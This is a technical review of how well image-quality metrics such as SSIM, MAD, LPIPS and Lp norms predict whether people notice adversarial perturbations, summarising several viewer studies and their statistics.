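This design suits a set of pictures whose distortions range from invisible to severe. A masking model is useful near the threshold of visibility but less so once every block is plainly damaged. Larson and Chandler argue that measures of structure such as SSIM are less useful near that threshold. They found MAD particularly strong on CSIQ, their own image collection, in which 14% of the pictures were rated within 5% of perfect quality. MAD's Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.947 on CSIQ, compared with 0.837 for SSIM.

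Unlike SSIM, which reaches its perfect value only if two pictures are identical, MAD is zero whenever its masking model predicts that no block shows a visible change, even if the pixels differ. A zero score is therefore a prediction that viewers won't notice the change, which makes it relevant to claims of imperceptibility. Researchers could test this prediction by checking whether viewers can detect changes that score zero, but Fezza and colleagues report only how well MAD predicts ratings across the whole scale.

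MAD does poorly on damage confined to small areas. On TID pictures with solid blocks pasted at random positions, its Spearman correlation was 0.161, compared with 0.891 for SSIM. On pictures with scattered bright and dark specks, it was 0.512, compared with 0.918 for PSNR. None of the six attacks that Fezza and colleagues used is designed to make changes like these, so their study didn't reveal this weakness.

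### How a wide range of strengths raises the correlation

A coarse score can have a correlation above 0.9 with people's ratings if the pictures differ enough. Suppose the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and a score sorts the pictures correctly into three equal bands but gives every picture in a band the same value. Its Pearson correlation with the ratings would be √(1 − 1/9), or about 0.94, slightly above the published figure for SSIM. The top band would cover ratings from 3.67 to 5, so a change that nobody can see would get the same score as one that everybody sees but doesn't mind.

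A standard formula estimates how far a correlation drops when the range narrows. The square of the correlation, r², is the share of the variance in the ratings that follows the metric, and 1 − r² is the share due to error. If the metric's scores spread over only a fraction u of their original standard deviation, the part that follows the metric shrinks to r²u², while the error stays as it was. The new correlation is

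r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With SSIM's r of 0.936 and a quarter of the original spread (u = 0.25), this comes to 0.234 / 0.423, or about 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.66 for PSNR and 0.75 for MAD.

These numbers are an illustration, not a finding from the 360 pictures. The formula assumes that ratings follow the metric in a straight line and scatter equally around it everywhere. Both assumptions probably fail near the top of the scale, where the ratings flatten out because no picture can score above 5, and may also scatter less. The formula's accuracy also depends on how the pictures are selected. Le and Schmidt (2006), writing about employment tests, note that the formula applies if selection depends only on the predictor's scores, which is rare in practice. Researchers who keep attacks to a small budget select pictures by attack strength, which is related to the metric but isn't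 the same thing.

It would be better to test this directly by recomputing the correlations for only the pictures rated 4 or higher. Fezza and colleagues' paper gives correlations only for the full set, but they published the pictures and ratings, so anyone could do this. The test would still use only twelve photographs, a small number for learning how the threshold of visibility varies between pictures.

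### Larger databases and a finer scale

Mezher, Deng and Karam (2022), in *Visual Quality Assessment of Adversarially Attacked Images*, built another database of attacked pictures that people had rated against the originals. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, criticised both studies for using the five-grade impairment scale, which gives the same grade to every change that people can't see.

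Liu and colleagues collected a much larger set of 10,586 altered copies of 400 photographs. They made the copies with twelve attacks, including some that change a few scattered pixels or small square regions. Sixty viewers took part, and 15 of them rated each picture. Viewers saw the original and the altered picture side by side for five seconds. If they noticed a difference, they graded how annoying it was, which gave a score below 80 out of 100. If they didn't, they opened a map of the differences between the two pictures and amplified it, from 5 times up to 20 times, until they could see a difference. The more amplification they needed, the higher the score, from 80 to 100.

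This scale separates faint changes, but its top fifth measures how large the pixel differences are rather than what people notice in the picture. PSNR computes something close to this, so that part of the scale may favour PSNR.

The handling of outliers is also a concern. Liu and colleagues report discarding any score outside the 95% confidence interval for the picture's mean. With 15 viewers, that interval extends only about half a standard deviation to either side. If the scores were normally distributed, the rule would discard about 60% of them, including those from viewers who noticed a change that most people missed.

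Liu and colleagues computed Pearson's coefficient without fitting a curve first, so only the Spearman figures are comparable between the two studies:

| Measure | Fezza and colleagues, six attacks | Liu and colleagues, twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.827 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.182 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.657 |

L2 and PSNR again tie, as they must, and outperform SSIM. This time they also outperform MAD, which is consistent with MAD's known weakness on local damage.

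The drop in L0's correlation is the most informative change. L0 ignores how much an attack altered each value, yet it correlated at 0.915 in the 2019 study. Presumably the weakest attacks there left many values unchanged after rounding, so the count of changed values rose with attack strength. In the newer set, that count is nearly useless because some attacks change only a few pixels, but by enough that people easily see the difference. The newer ratings cover almost the whole scale, so a narrow range is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower correlations. The greater variety of attacks is a better explanation, though the scale and the viewers also differed.

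Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on visible changes only and found that the existing metrics still did poorly. They took this as evidence that people perceive adversarial changes differently from ordinary distortions. That may be true, but removing the top of the rating scale also narrows the range of ratings, which tends to lower correlations for any kind of distortion.

They also trained a neural network to predict the ratings, and it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.978 on photographs it had not seen in training. When trained on the ordinary distortions of TID2013 instead, the same network reached 0.875 on the attacked pictures, slightly below PSNR. Most of its advantage therefore came from learning these particular attacks and this rating procedure, and it may not carry over to attacks missing from the training set. *SCOOTER* (2025) found even less consistency for attacks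 that don't try to stay close to the original pixel by pixel. None of fifteen full-reference metrics, including MAD, reliably followed people's ratings across six such attacks.

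## A study that let viewers set their own detection thresholds

Rating studies check whether a metric puts pictures in the right order, from invisible damage to severe. Sen and colleagues looked instead at the score each metric gives when people start to notice a change. Their participants strengthened a change step by step and stopped when it became just noticeable. As far as people could tell, all the pictures they submitted were equally different from the originals, so a metric that tracks noticing should give them all the same score. Correlation can't test this, because the human judgment is the same for every picture. For each original, 1 − SSIM varied by a factor of more than 10,000. Much of that factor comes from how the researchers summarised the data, but SSIM did give different scores to equally noticeable changes.

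### Three pictures and ten patterns of change

The original images were photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat that often appear in papers on adversarial attacks, resized to 299 by 299 pixels. The researchers prepared ten patterns of change for each photograph, and participants controlled only the strength of each pattern.

Eight of the patterns change chosen pixel values by one level per step, raising values below 128 and lowering the rest, which leaves room for 128 steps before any value reaches the end of the scale. These patterns differ in how many values they change (1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203), whether they affect only red or all three colours, and where the changes fall (in a central rectangle, on scattered dots or around the animal's eyes). The other two patterns came from the FGSM and PGD attacks on the image classifier Inception V3.

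Each trial began with the original, and participants could return to it at any point by undoing the change. The screen didn't show the change's current strength. Sen and colleagues shuffled the trials once and used that order for everyone, so practice and tiredness affected the same trials for all participants. A pattern that came up late may have a lower threshold partly because people had learned how these pictures change.

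### Attention checks and giving up

The researchers recruited 68 workers with good records on Mechanical Turk and paid them $5 each for about half an hour. Four of the 34 trials were guard trials, in which a new picture stayed unchanged for 19 steps and turned into a very noisy version at step 20. The analysis uses only data from the 42 participants who submitted between steps 18 and 22 on all four guard trials.

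Guard trials also give a rough check on false alarms, since anyone who reported a change before step 18 was reporting one that wasn't there. The remaining 42 participants therefore didn't readily report changes in an unaltered picture, at least on these four trials. The researchers don't say how many of the other 26 submitted too early rather than too late, which would have given some idea of the false-alarm rate before the exclusions.

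Participants could give up if they still saw nothing after 128 steps. They did so in 13.2% of trials, mostly with the two patterns that changed only the red value of a single pixel. They gave up on 50.8% of the trials with one of these patterns and 51.6% with the other.

### One comparison that rules out every norm

If a pattern changes s values by a levels each, its Lp norm is a × s^(1/p). Two patterns that change the same number of values by the same amount therefore have equal Lp norms for any p, so every Lp norm predicts that people will notice both patterns at the same strength.

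Viewers' detection thresholds differed even when the same number of colour values changed. On the cat image, the median threshold was 62 levels for 288 scattered red values but 37 for 288 red values around the eyes, where people presumably look first. On the panda image, it was 57.5 levels for 288 scattered red values but 31 when 96 scattered pixels changed in all three colours, which is also 288 values. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance.

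The norms also imply that changing more values by the same amount can't make a change harder to notice. But in the panda picture, participants noticed a change to a square of 101 by 101 pixels when it reached 6 levels, and noticed a change to the whole picture only when it reached 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur. Changing the whole picture removes that edge.

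The table gives the panda thresholds that can be read or worked out from the published figures, and the L2 and L3 norms calculated from those thresholds. Because each pattern changes every value it alters by the same amount, the threshold in levels is also the L∞ norm.

| Change to the panda | Values changed | Median threshold (levels) | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red value | 1 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
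| Scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 | 976 | 380 |
| Scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 613 |
| FGSM attack | nearly all | 4 | about 2,070 | about 258 |

FGSM and the whole-picture change both move nearly every pixel value by the same number of levels, so at equal strength they are nearly the same size under every norm. People noticed FGSM at less than half the strength needed for them to notice the whole-picture change. FGSM looks like noise, while the whole-picture change gently reduces the contrast.

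### A limit of 8 that is too loose and too tight

Attack papers often set an L∞ limit of 8 levels out of 255. Sen and colleagues give an example of each way this limit can fail.

In the cat example, a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels fades towards mid-grey, a pattern that wasn't optimised to fool the classifier. Inception V3's classification changes from cat to lynx at a strength of 20, but the median participant didn't notice the rectangle until 35. Strengths from 20 to 34 therefore fool the classifier and go unnoticed by many viewers, yet a defence built around a limit of 8 doesn't cover them.

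In the panda example, by contrast, the median participant noticed the FGSM attack at 4 levels, so most participants would notice an attack that used the full limit of 8.

Choosing a different limit doesn't solve the problem, even for a single picture. A limit that excludes visible FGSM attacks on the panda has to be below 4 levels, but that also excludes scattered coloured pixels that the median participant didn't notice until they reached 31 levels.

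The cat example is probably the more reliable of the two. An inspector who sees only the finished picture should find the rectangle even harder to notice than the participants did. But that inspector might also miss the FGSM noise at 4 levels, or even at 8. The thresholds are also medians. Sen and colleagues write that people cannot tell the altered cats from the original at strengths below 35, but half of the participants had noticed the change by 35, and some must have seen it earlier.

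### κ and what drives it

To summarise the mismatch, the published version of the study introduces a number called κ. For one original picture and one metric d,

κ(d) = largest d at threshold / smallest d at threshold,

where both are taken over the ten patterns. If the metric matched perception perfectly, every just-noticeable picture would be at the same distance from the original and κ would be 1. The table shows the values based on median thresholds, leaving out the trials in which people gave up.

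| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network embedding | 476 to 575 | 627 to 854 | 355 to 389 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |

(The published L1 value for the macaw is 499,559. This is almost certainly a misprint, because only 49,559 fits the other norms.)

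Sen and colleagues call their estimate of κ an underestimate, since testing more patterns could only widen the range. This assumes that the thresholds are exact. Errors in the thresholds push κ up, because the largest and smallest of ten noisy values will differ even if the metric is perfect. But this effect is small, because if each of the ten were typically off by 10%, a perfect metric would have a κ of about 1.4, far below 11.

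The two patterns at the extremes matter much more. For the panda and the cat, κ for L1 is 517.9 times κ for L2. This ratio is the square root of 268,203, which the formula for the norms gives if the largest distance comes from changing the whole picture and the smallest from changing a single value. So κ for L1 and L2 compares just two patterns, and about half the participants never saw one of them.

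Leaving out the people who gave up makes the single-value threshold too low. On the macaw, L2's κ of 95.7 is 4,402 for the whole-picture change divided by about 46 for the single value. If more than half of the participants gave up on that picture, as seems likely from the average over all three, the true median for the single value is above 128 and κ is at most about 34. The panda thresholds also look odd, because the median for one red value (34.5) is lower than the median for 288 scattered ones (57.5). The single pixel may have fallen on plain dark fur, or some people who saw nothing may have guessed instead of giving up, particularly as the instructions said that payment would depend on performance.

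Excluding the single-value change, the panda thresholds in the earlier table span a factor of about 9 for L2 and 14 for L∞, but only about 3 for L3. L2 gives too much weight to the number of changed values, and L∞ ignores it. L3 falls between them and does fairly well on these patterns, though the thresholds come from one picture and the table omits several patterns.

The single-value patterns affect SSIM most because it averages over windows. Sen and colleagues used windows of 7 by 7 pixels, of which 85,849 fit into a picture of this size, and a single pixel appears in at most 49 of them. Even if SSIM dropped to 0 in all 49, the average would fall by less than 0.0006, whereas a change to the whole picture affects every window. SSIM is therefore weak at detecting tiny isolated specks, which matters if somebody notices the pixel, but few attacks consist of one barely visible speck.

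The embedding results also need careful interpretation. The embedding is the list of 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, and the researchers measured the distance between embeddings with the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. On the macaw, the median L2 distance at threshold was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for the PGD attack. The PGD attack was computed to change this network's output, so it isn't surprising that it moves the activations further than an equally visible arbitrary pattern. LPIPS works differently and usually relies on another network, so these results are little evidence of how it would have done.

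### Taking the square root of 1 − SSIM

κ also depends on the scale of the metric. Raising all of a metric's scores to a power c raises κ to the same power:

κ(d^c) = κ(d)^c.

Mean squared error, for example, carries exactly the same information as L2, but it grows with the square of L2, so its κ on the panda would be 142.6², or about 20,300. That is close to the figure for 1 − SSIM, even though a suitable limit on mean squared error would allow an attacker exactly the same pictures as a limit on L2.

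The comparison between SSIM and the norms has this problem. Doubling the strength of a change doubles any Lp norm, but it roughly quadruples 1 − SSIM as long as the change is small, because 1 − SSIM is built from squared differences. Taking the square root puts the two on a similar footing. Sen and colleagues don't do this, but it is easy to do with their published values:

| Measure | Summary of thresholds | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
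|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(1 − SSIM) | Median | 167 | 239 | 109 |
| L2 | Median | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| √(1 − SSIM) | First quartile | 128 | 505 | 262 |
| L2 | First quartile | 163 | 45.9 | 61.4 |

Judged by the medians, SSIM is now close to L2 for the panda and the cat, and about 2.5 times worse for the macaw. These comparisons are approximate because some of the changes were too large for the squared relationship to hold exactly.

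The quartile rows come from a second analysis in the paper, which keeps the trials where people gave up and treats the thresholds for those trials as infinite. It uses the first quartile because the median would be infinite for some patterns. In this analysis, SSIM is better than L2 on the panda but 11 times worse on the macaw. Switching from medians to quartiles moved κ for SSIM and L2 in opposite directions on all three pictures. Because the comparison depends so much on the choice of summary, these data can't reliably show how much worse SSIM is than L2, or whether it is worse at all on a given picture.

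The finding that κ isn't 1 is more robust. If two just-noticeable pictures have different scores, no order-preserving rescaling can make those scores equal. A single cut-off on SSIM will therefore treat some equally noticeable changes differently, whether the paper states it as 1 − SSIM or as a square root. The same is true of the norms and the embedding. The high correlations from the laboratory ratings are consistent with this, because those ratings covered the whole range of damage and only noise-like attacks. Sen and colleagues kept visibility fixed and varied the pattern, which is a much harder test for a metric.

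### Different rankings from the same data

In the 2019 preprint, Sen and colleagues tested nine hypotheses about particular pairs of patterns, then ranked the metrics by how much their scores varied across all the pictures participants submitted, instead of using κ. To put the metrics on a common scale, they divided each score by the distance between the original and a completely black picture, then took the standard deviation. L3 had the lowest standard deviation, so they called it the best approximation among the measures they tested.

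Sen's doctoral dissertation, *Learning with the Help of a Teacher* (2020), repeats this analysis and gives the full order, which is L3, L2, the earth mover's distance, L1, 1 − SSIM, L∞ and the embedding. (The earth mover's distance measures the work needed to turn one picture's histogram of pixel values into the other's, so it ignores where those values are in the picture.) When the metrics are ranked by κ instead, L∞ rises from second-last to joint first with L3, and the embedding rises from last to well ahead of SSIM, L1 and the earth mover's distance.

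The reversal happens because κ is a ratio and is very sensitive to scores near zero, while the standard deviation depends mainly on the large scores. Rescaling the scores can improve one measure and worsen the other. Suppose 1 − SSIM is 0.01 for one picture whose change is just noticeable and 0.25 for another. The ratio is 25 and the gap is 0.24. Taking square roots changes the scores to 0.1 and 0.5, which improves the ratio to 5 but widens the gap to 0.4.

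The published paper leaves out the hypothesis tests and no longer recommends L3. It concludes only that none of the measures matches human perception well, and the data support that conclusion more firmly than they support either ranking. It also acknowledges that three photographs are very few. None of the versions tests LPIPS or MAD, the metric that did best in the laboratory ratings. The preprint announced the release of all the behavioural data, which would let other researchers compute both metrics on the participants' submitted pictures without a new experiment.

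## LPIPS tested across seven kinds of image attack

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted one measure that could limit any attack on a picture, whatever kind of change the attack made, so they built their comparison around LPIPS, which Sen and colleagues left out of theirs. They showed online viewers pictures from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Across the attack settings, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pictures that viewers called different from the original.

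The attacks vary much more than the noise-like ones in the laboratory rating study. One limits the L∞ norm of the change to the image, and another limits the L2 norm. The JPEG attack alters the frequency components that JPEG compression stores. StAdv moves pixels by small distances, and ReColorAdv changes colours consistently across the whole picture. The researchers developed the other two, PPGD and LPA, which limit the LPIPS distance from the original image. The photographs came from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and each attack targeted a classifier that the researchers had trained to resist it.

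### One second, a blank, one second

Viewers on Mechanical Turk saw two pictures for one second each, with a blank screen for 250 milliseconds between them, and judged whether the pictures were the same or different. Zhang and colleagues had used this test for ordinary distortions. Laidlaw and colleagues call the share of "different" answers the attack's perceptibility.

Viewers also saw identical pairs and called only 4.1% of them different. An attack that gets 30% "different" answers is therefore clearly visible to some people. But such a low false-alarm rate also suggests that viewers were cautious and may not have reported differences they were unsure of.

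The paper reports about 14,000 answers for 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. (It also reports about 1,000 answers for each of the 21 attack settings, which would make 21,000, the total in the conference slides by Laidlaw and colleagues.)

Noticing a change is harder under these conditions than with two pictures side by side, where people can look back and forth at the same spot until they are sure. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so in one second they can examine only a few spots, which they then have to remember across the blank. The blank also removes the flicker that would draw attention to a change if one picture directly replaced the other.

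A low rate in this test therefore doesn't show that people would still miss the change if they had more time to look. More time could also change the ranking of the attacks, because a colour cast over the whole picture is visible wherever viewers look, but they notice a small flaw only if they happen to look at it.

### LPIPS without the learned weights

The version of LPIPS in this study leaves out the learned weights of the standard one and takes a square root at the end. With ŷₗ and ŷ′ₗ for the rescaled activations at layer l,

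d(x, x′) = √( Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖ŷₗ − ŷ′ₗ‖² ).

This is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two long lists of normalised activations.

Its values can't be compared with standard LPIPS values, because it takes a square root, which turns 0.25 into 0.5, and omits the channel weights. Squaring the result doesn't recover the standard score, because the omitted weights differ between channels. Suppose two altered pictures are both at a distance of 0.5 from their originals. In the first, the whole difference is in channels with a standard weight of 0.5, so standard LPIPS would be 0.25 × 0.5², or 0.0625. In the second, it is in channels with a weight of 0.1, so standard LPIPS would be 0.25 × 0.1², or 0.0025.

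The same limit of 0.5 also allows different changes depending on which network computes the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compared its activations at five layers. These activations are never negative, so the squared distance between two images' rescaled activations is at most 2 at each layer. The sum over five layers is at most 10, so the final distance can't exceed √10, or about 3.16. The researchers note that distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice as large as those from ResNet-50, a deeper classifier.

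### Two versions of the study

In the published version, AlexNet had the highest correlation, 0.94, and ResNet-50 was slightly lower. The slides give 0.88 for L2. An untrained network with random weights did better than L2, so its correlation lies between 0.88 and 0.94. Training a network to recognise objects therefore added less than 0.06. The published figure shows SSIM as a bar without a number, on an axis from 0.6 to 1, so its value can only be estimated.

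The gap between LPIPS and L2 is also uncertain, because each correlation is based on only 21 points. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.98 for LPIPS and from 0.72 to 0.95 for L2. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, since both correlations come from the same pictures. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 21 points come from seven attacks at three strengths each rather than 21 independent attacks.

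The 2020 preprint describes an earlier run with a different task and twice as many attacks. Viewers saw each pair for two seconds and chose which picture was the original.

| | 2020 preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Question to viewers | Which is the original? | Same or different? |
| Kinds of attack | 14 | 7 |
| Attack settings | 37 | 21 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| SSIM | 0.68 | bar only |
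| L2 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

(The preprint's text gives 0.84 for AlexNet, but its table gives 0.85.)

All the correlations available for both versions are higher in the second, and L2's rose most. The researchers changed both the task and the attacks, so the figures don't show which change was responsible. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the increase. The second version dropped attacks that add artificial fog or snow or warp the picture elastically, which can produce a large L2 for reasons that have little to do with how visible they are. As in the rating studies, L2 does well when the attacks are similar and badly when they are varied.

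The preprint is therefore better evidence that LPIPS improves on the older measures, even though its headline number is lower. LPIPS led SSIM by 0.17 and L2 by 0.27 on the preprint's more varied attacks, but led L2 by only 0.06 in the published version.

### Detection rates for each attack

The preprint's appendix lists how often viewers correctly chose the original; guessing would give 50%. The table shows the attacks that correspond to the seven in the published version, which tests classifiers at the same medium strengths.

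| Attack (limits) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 57% | 63% | 82% |
| L2 (600, 1,200 and 2,400) | 54% | 62% | 82% |
| JPEG (0.0625, 0.125 and 0.25) | 55% | 68% | 87% |
| StAdv (0.025, 0.05 and 0.1) | 56% | 67% | 79% |
| ReColorAdv (0.03, 0.06 and 0.12) | 61% | 76% | 89% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 53% | 59% | 75% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 63% | 71% | 77% |

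The other seven attacks fell in a similar range, from 53% to 64% at small strengths and from 80% to 89% at large ones.

These percentages do not measure the same thing as the share of "different" answers in the published version. A viewer with a d′ of 1 would choose correctly about 76% of the time in a forced choice, but would report only about 23% of the changes in a same-different test with 4.1% false alarms, by the rough yes-or-no formula. Readers who see "perceptibility" figures from both versions could easily mistake this gap for a large difference in visibility. The forced choice also requires more than noticing a change, because a viewer can see that two pictures differ in colour without knowing which is the original.

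At the common L∞ limit of 8 levels, viewers chose correctly 82% of the time after only two seconds. If people either see the change or guess, they saw it in 64% of pairs. Many attacks that use the full limit are therefore visible next to the original. At 4 levels, the same calculation gives 26%. This is lower than in the panda experiment, where the median participant noticed the FGSM attack at 4 levels, but those participants had as long as they liked and watched the noise grow.

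The table also helps explain the high correlations. The researchers grouped the strengths so that attacks with the same label would be about equally visible. A score that recorded only the label, with 1 for small, 2 for medium and 3 for large, would correlate with the detection rates at 0.90 over the 21 settings in the table and at 0.91 over all 37, where LPIPS's correlation is lower. The comparison is unfair to LPIPS, which is computed from the images without the labels. But it shows that a score can reach a correlation of 0.91 without distinguishing between attacks that have the same label.

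### Attack averages and single pictures

Both versions report attack-level correlations, computed over averages for each attack setting, which leaves open whether LPIPS can predict which individual pictures people notice.

Suppose a weak attack has an average LPIPS distance of 0.3 and viewers notice 10% of its pictures, while a strong one has an average of 0.9 and viewers notice 60%. In both attacks, viewers mainly notice the pictures with a lot of clear sky, but LPIPS doesn't give those pictures higher distances than the rest. The attack with the higher average is also the one viewers notice more often, yet LPIPS can't help predict which pictures within either attack will go unnoticed. An attacker who wants one particular picture to pass an inspector needs a metric that predicts detection for individual pairs of original and altered pictures.

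A pair-level test has to allow for the small number of answers per pair. If half of all viewers would notice the change in a pair, the rate measured from five answers can easily be 20% or 80%. If the true rates for single pairs averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, even a metric that predicted them perfectly would correlate at about 0.71 with the measured rates, so a coefficient of 0.6 would be a good result.

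Researchers already score metrics on single pairs in the same-different test by Zhang and colleagues, who collected three answers for each of 9,600 pairs, or 28,800 in total. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains that the evaluation ranks the pairs by the metric's distance. A good metric gives the smallest distances to the pairs that people most often call the same. The distortions in that set are not attacks, but the method would work just as well on attacked pictures. Nobody would need to recruit new viewers, because the viewing data from the study by Laidlaw and colleagues can be downloaded from its code repository, *perceptual advex*. No pair-level reanalysis of those data appears to have been published yet.

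The closest available evidence comes from *SCOOTER*, which compared several metrics with people's ratings image by image. Of these, TOPIQ, a learned quality metric, agreed best with people overall, but its rank correlation rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three of the six attacks. These correlations are lower than 0.94 partly because participants in *SCOOTER* rated whether single images looked real, which a metric that measures distance from an original isn't designed to predict. The rest of the difference could come from the attacks, which don't keep each pixel close to its original value, or from comparing scores for individual images instead of averages.

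### Newer learned metrics

Several newer metrics predict similarity judgements better than LPIPS does, but that doesn't establish that they predict whether people notice a change. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) measures the distance between images using versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, that were trained further to resist attacks. When people chose which of two distorted patches was closer to the original, one of these versions matched their choices 74.0% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary CLIP network of the same design.

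In their preprint, Laidlaw and colleagues found the opposite pattern for detection. LPIPS distances from normally trained networks correlated with detection rates at 0.81 to 0.85. For networks trained to resist attacks, the correlations were only 0.61 to 0.70, about the same as SSIM's 0.68. A likely reason is that this training makes a network respond less to small changes that shouldn't affect the label, even if people can see them. That could help in judging which of two obviously distorted patches is closer to the original, but hurt in detecting a faint change. The two studies used different networks and pictures, so their results don't contradict each other, but a better score on the first task doesn't show that a network will do better on the second.

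DreamSim, another learned metric, can instead exaggerate changes. *LipSim* (2023) reports that tiny perturbations made DreamSim give large distances between images that look identical. No published work appears to test DreamSim or the robust CLIP distances against the detection data from the seven attacks.

### LPIPS as a limit on attacks and training

Besides using LPIPS to describe finished images, Laidlaw and colleagues used it as d in the attacker's constraint. An attack could therefore make any kind of change as long as the LPIPS distance stayed within ε.

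PPGD does this in small steps. Each step estimates how changes to the pixels would alter the network's activations, then makes the change that raises the classifier's loss most for a fixed movement in LPIPS. If the image ends up more than ε from the original, PPGD scales down the whole change until the distance equals ε. LPA subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the distance exceeds ε. It starts with a small penalty, multiplies it by ten each time the result is still too far from the original, and scales down the final change in the same way if necessary.

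Such a limit can guarantee imperceptibility only if changes at equal distances are roughly equally visible, including in pictures optimised under an LPIPS limit. The detection rates allow a partial check. PPGD and LPA were tested at the same three limits, and viewers chose the original more often with LPA at each one. At a limit of 0.5, the rates were 59% for PPGD and 71% for LPA. After correction for guessing, people saw the change in about 18% of PPGD pairs and 42% of LPA pairs. The appendix lists the limits but not the distances the pictures reached, so part of the gap may be due to PPGD using less of its allowance.

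Laidlaw and colleagues also trained classifiers on pictures altered by a faster version of LPA, a method they call perceptual adversarial training. They tested the ImageNet-100 classifiers on the L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. The best perceptually trained classifier withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for the best one trained on just one of the five. This gain suggests that an LPIPS limit covers many kinds of change at once.

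It is weaker evidence about what people notice. A defence can benefit from training on visible changes as well as invisible ones, so the limit can be useful without matching the threshold of visibility. The classifier that reached 32.5% also used its own activations to compute LPIPS, and these changed during training. In the preprint, distances from a network trained this way had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's detection, lower than SSIM's. The version that used AlexNet's distances, which correlated much better with detection, withstood all five attacks on only 25.5% of pictures.

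## What happens when an attack optimises against the metric

PPGD and LPA search for the most damaging change that keeps the LPIPS distance small. Most of the correlations in the viewing studies come from pictures that nobody had optimised against the metric being tested, so they are a poor guide to how well a metric tracks what people notice under such attacks.

An attacker who searches for changes that score well will tend to find ones the metric overrates. Suppose a metric predicts MOS with a typical error of 0.4 points, about SSIM's figure in the laboratory rating study, and its errors are normally distributed. For a million different changes that viewers would all rate 3, "slightly annoying", the average prediction is 3, but the highest will be nearly five standard deviations above that, at about 4.9, which is close to "imperceptible". An attacker who picks changes by their score will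 end up with that one, even though the metric is still as accurate as before on a change picked at random.

Real optimisers compute how the score responds to every pixel value, so they can find errors that a million random draws would miss. But a metric's errors needn't follow a normal curve, and a firm upper bound on them would limit the damage. Tuning anything to raise a score also selects for the metric's errors, as when speech systems are trained to raise PESQ. An attack that computes the metric only at the end avoids most of this selection.

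### Two kinds of error

A metric can give a large distance to a change that nobody sees, or a small distance to one that people see easily. Only the second error undermines a claim of imperceptibility, because a visible attack then stays within the distance limit.

Most experiments that attack metrics make the metric report a large distance for a faint change, probably because this error is easier to demonstrate. The researcher keeps the pixel change tiny and drives the distance up. Demonstrating the opposite error, a small distance for a visible change, requires confirming that people see the change. A metric that makes one error doesn't necessarily make the other.

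### Letting viewers set the limit

In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked no-reference quality models, which score a picture without comparing it to the original. They wanted to change the predicted quality as much as possible while the picture looked the same to people, and they didn't trust any metric to decide what was visible.

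They give three reasons for not simply fixing a limit on a full-reference metric. Two pictures at the same distance from the original can differ drastically in quality. The right limit also varies from picture to picture. And an optimiser working under a fixed limit tends to use all of it, which makes the result less likely to stay below the JND. So they put the metric into the objective instead, and searched for the picture x that solves

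maximise λ(f(x) − q)² − D(x, x₀).

Here x₀ is the starting picture, q is its human quality rating, f is the model under attack and D is a full-reference metric. A larger λ gives more weight to changing the prediction and less to staying close to x₀. The researchers made 32 altered versions of each starting picture, one for each of 32 values of λ, and asked viewers which ones they could tell apart from x₀.

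Fifteen people viewed the pictures in an office with controlled lighting, from a distance of twice the screen height. They saw the starting picture and an altered version in random order, for one second each with half a second of grey in between, and said whether the two looked different. The researchers counted a version as below the just noticeable difference (JND) if viewers failed to distinguish it from the starting picture 75% of the time. Among the versions that passed, they kept the one that changed the model's prediction most.

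Attacking four models on twelve starting pictures, with each of four metrics as D, produced 192 final pictures. The metrics were L∞, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, which compares both the structure and the texture of a neural network's activations. Before the attack, each model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 or more with human ratings. On the twelve starting pictures and their twelve altered versions combined, the correlations fell to between −0.18 and 0.24.

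The table shows how far each attack moved the predictions. Each figure is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible change to the actual change, averaged over twelve pictures. A smaller number means a stronger attack, and 0 is the strongest possible.

| Model attacked | L∞ | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CORNIA | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
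| Ma19 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| UNIQUE | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

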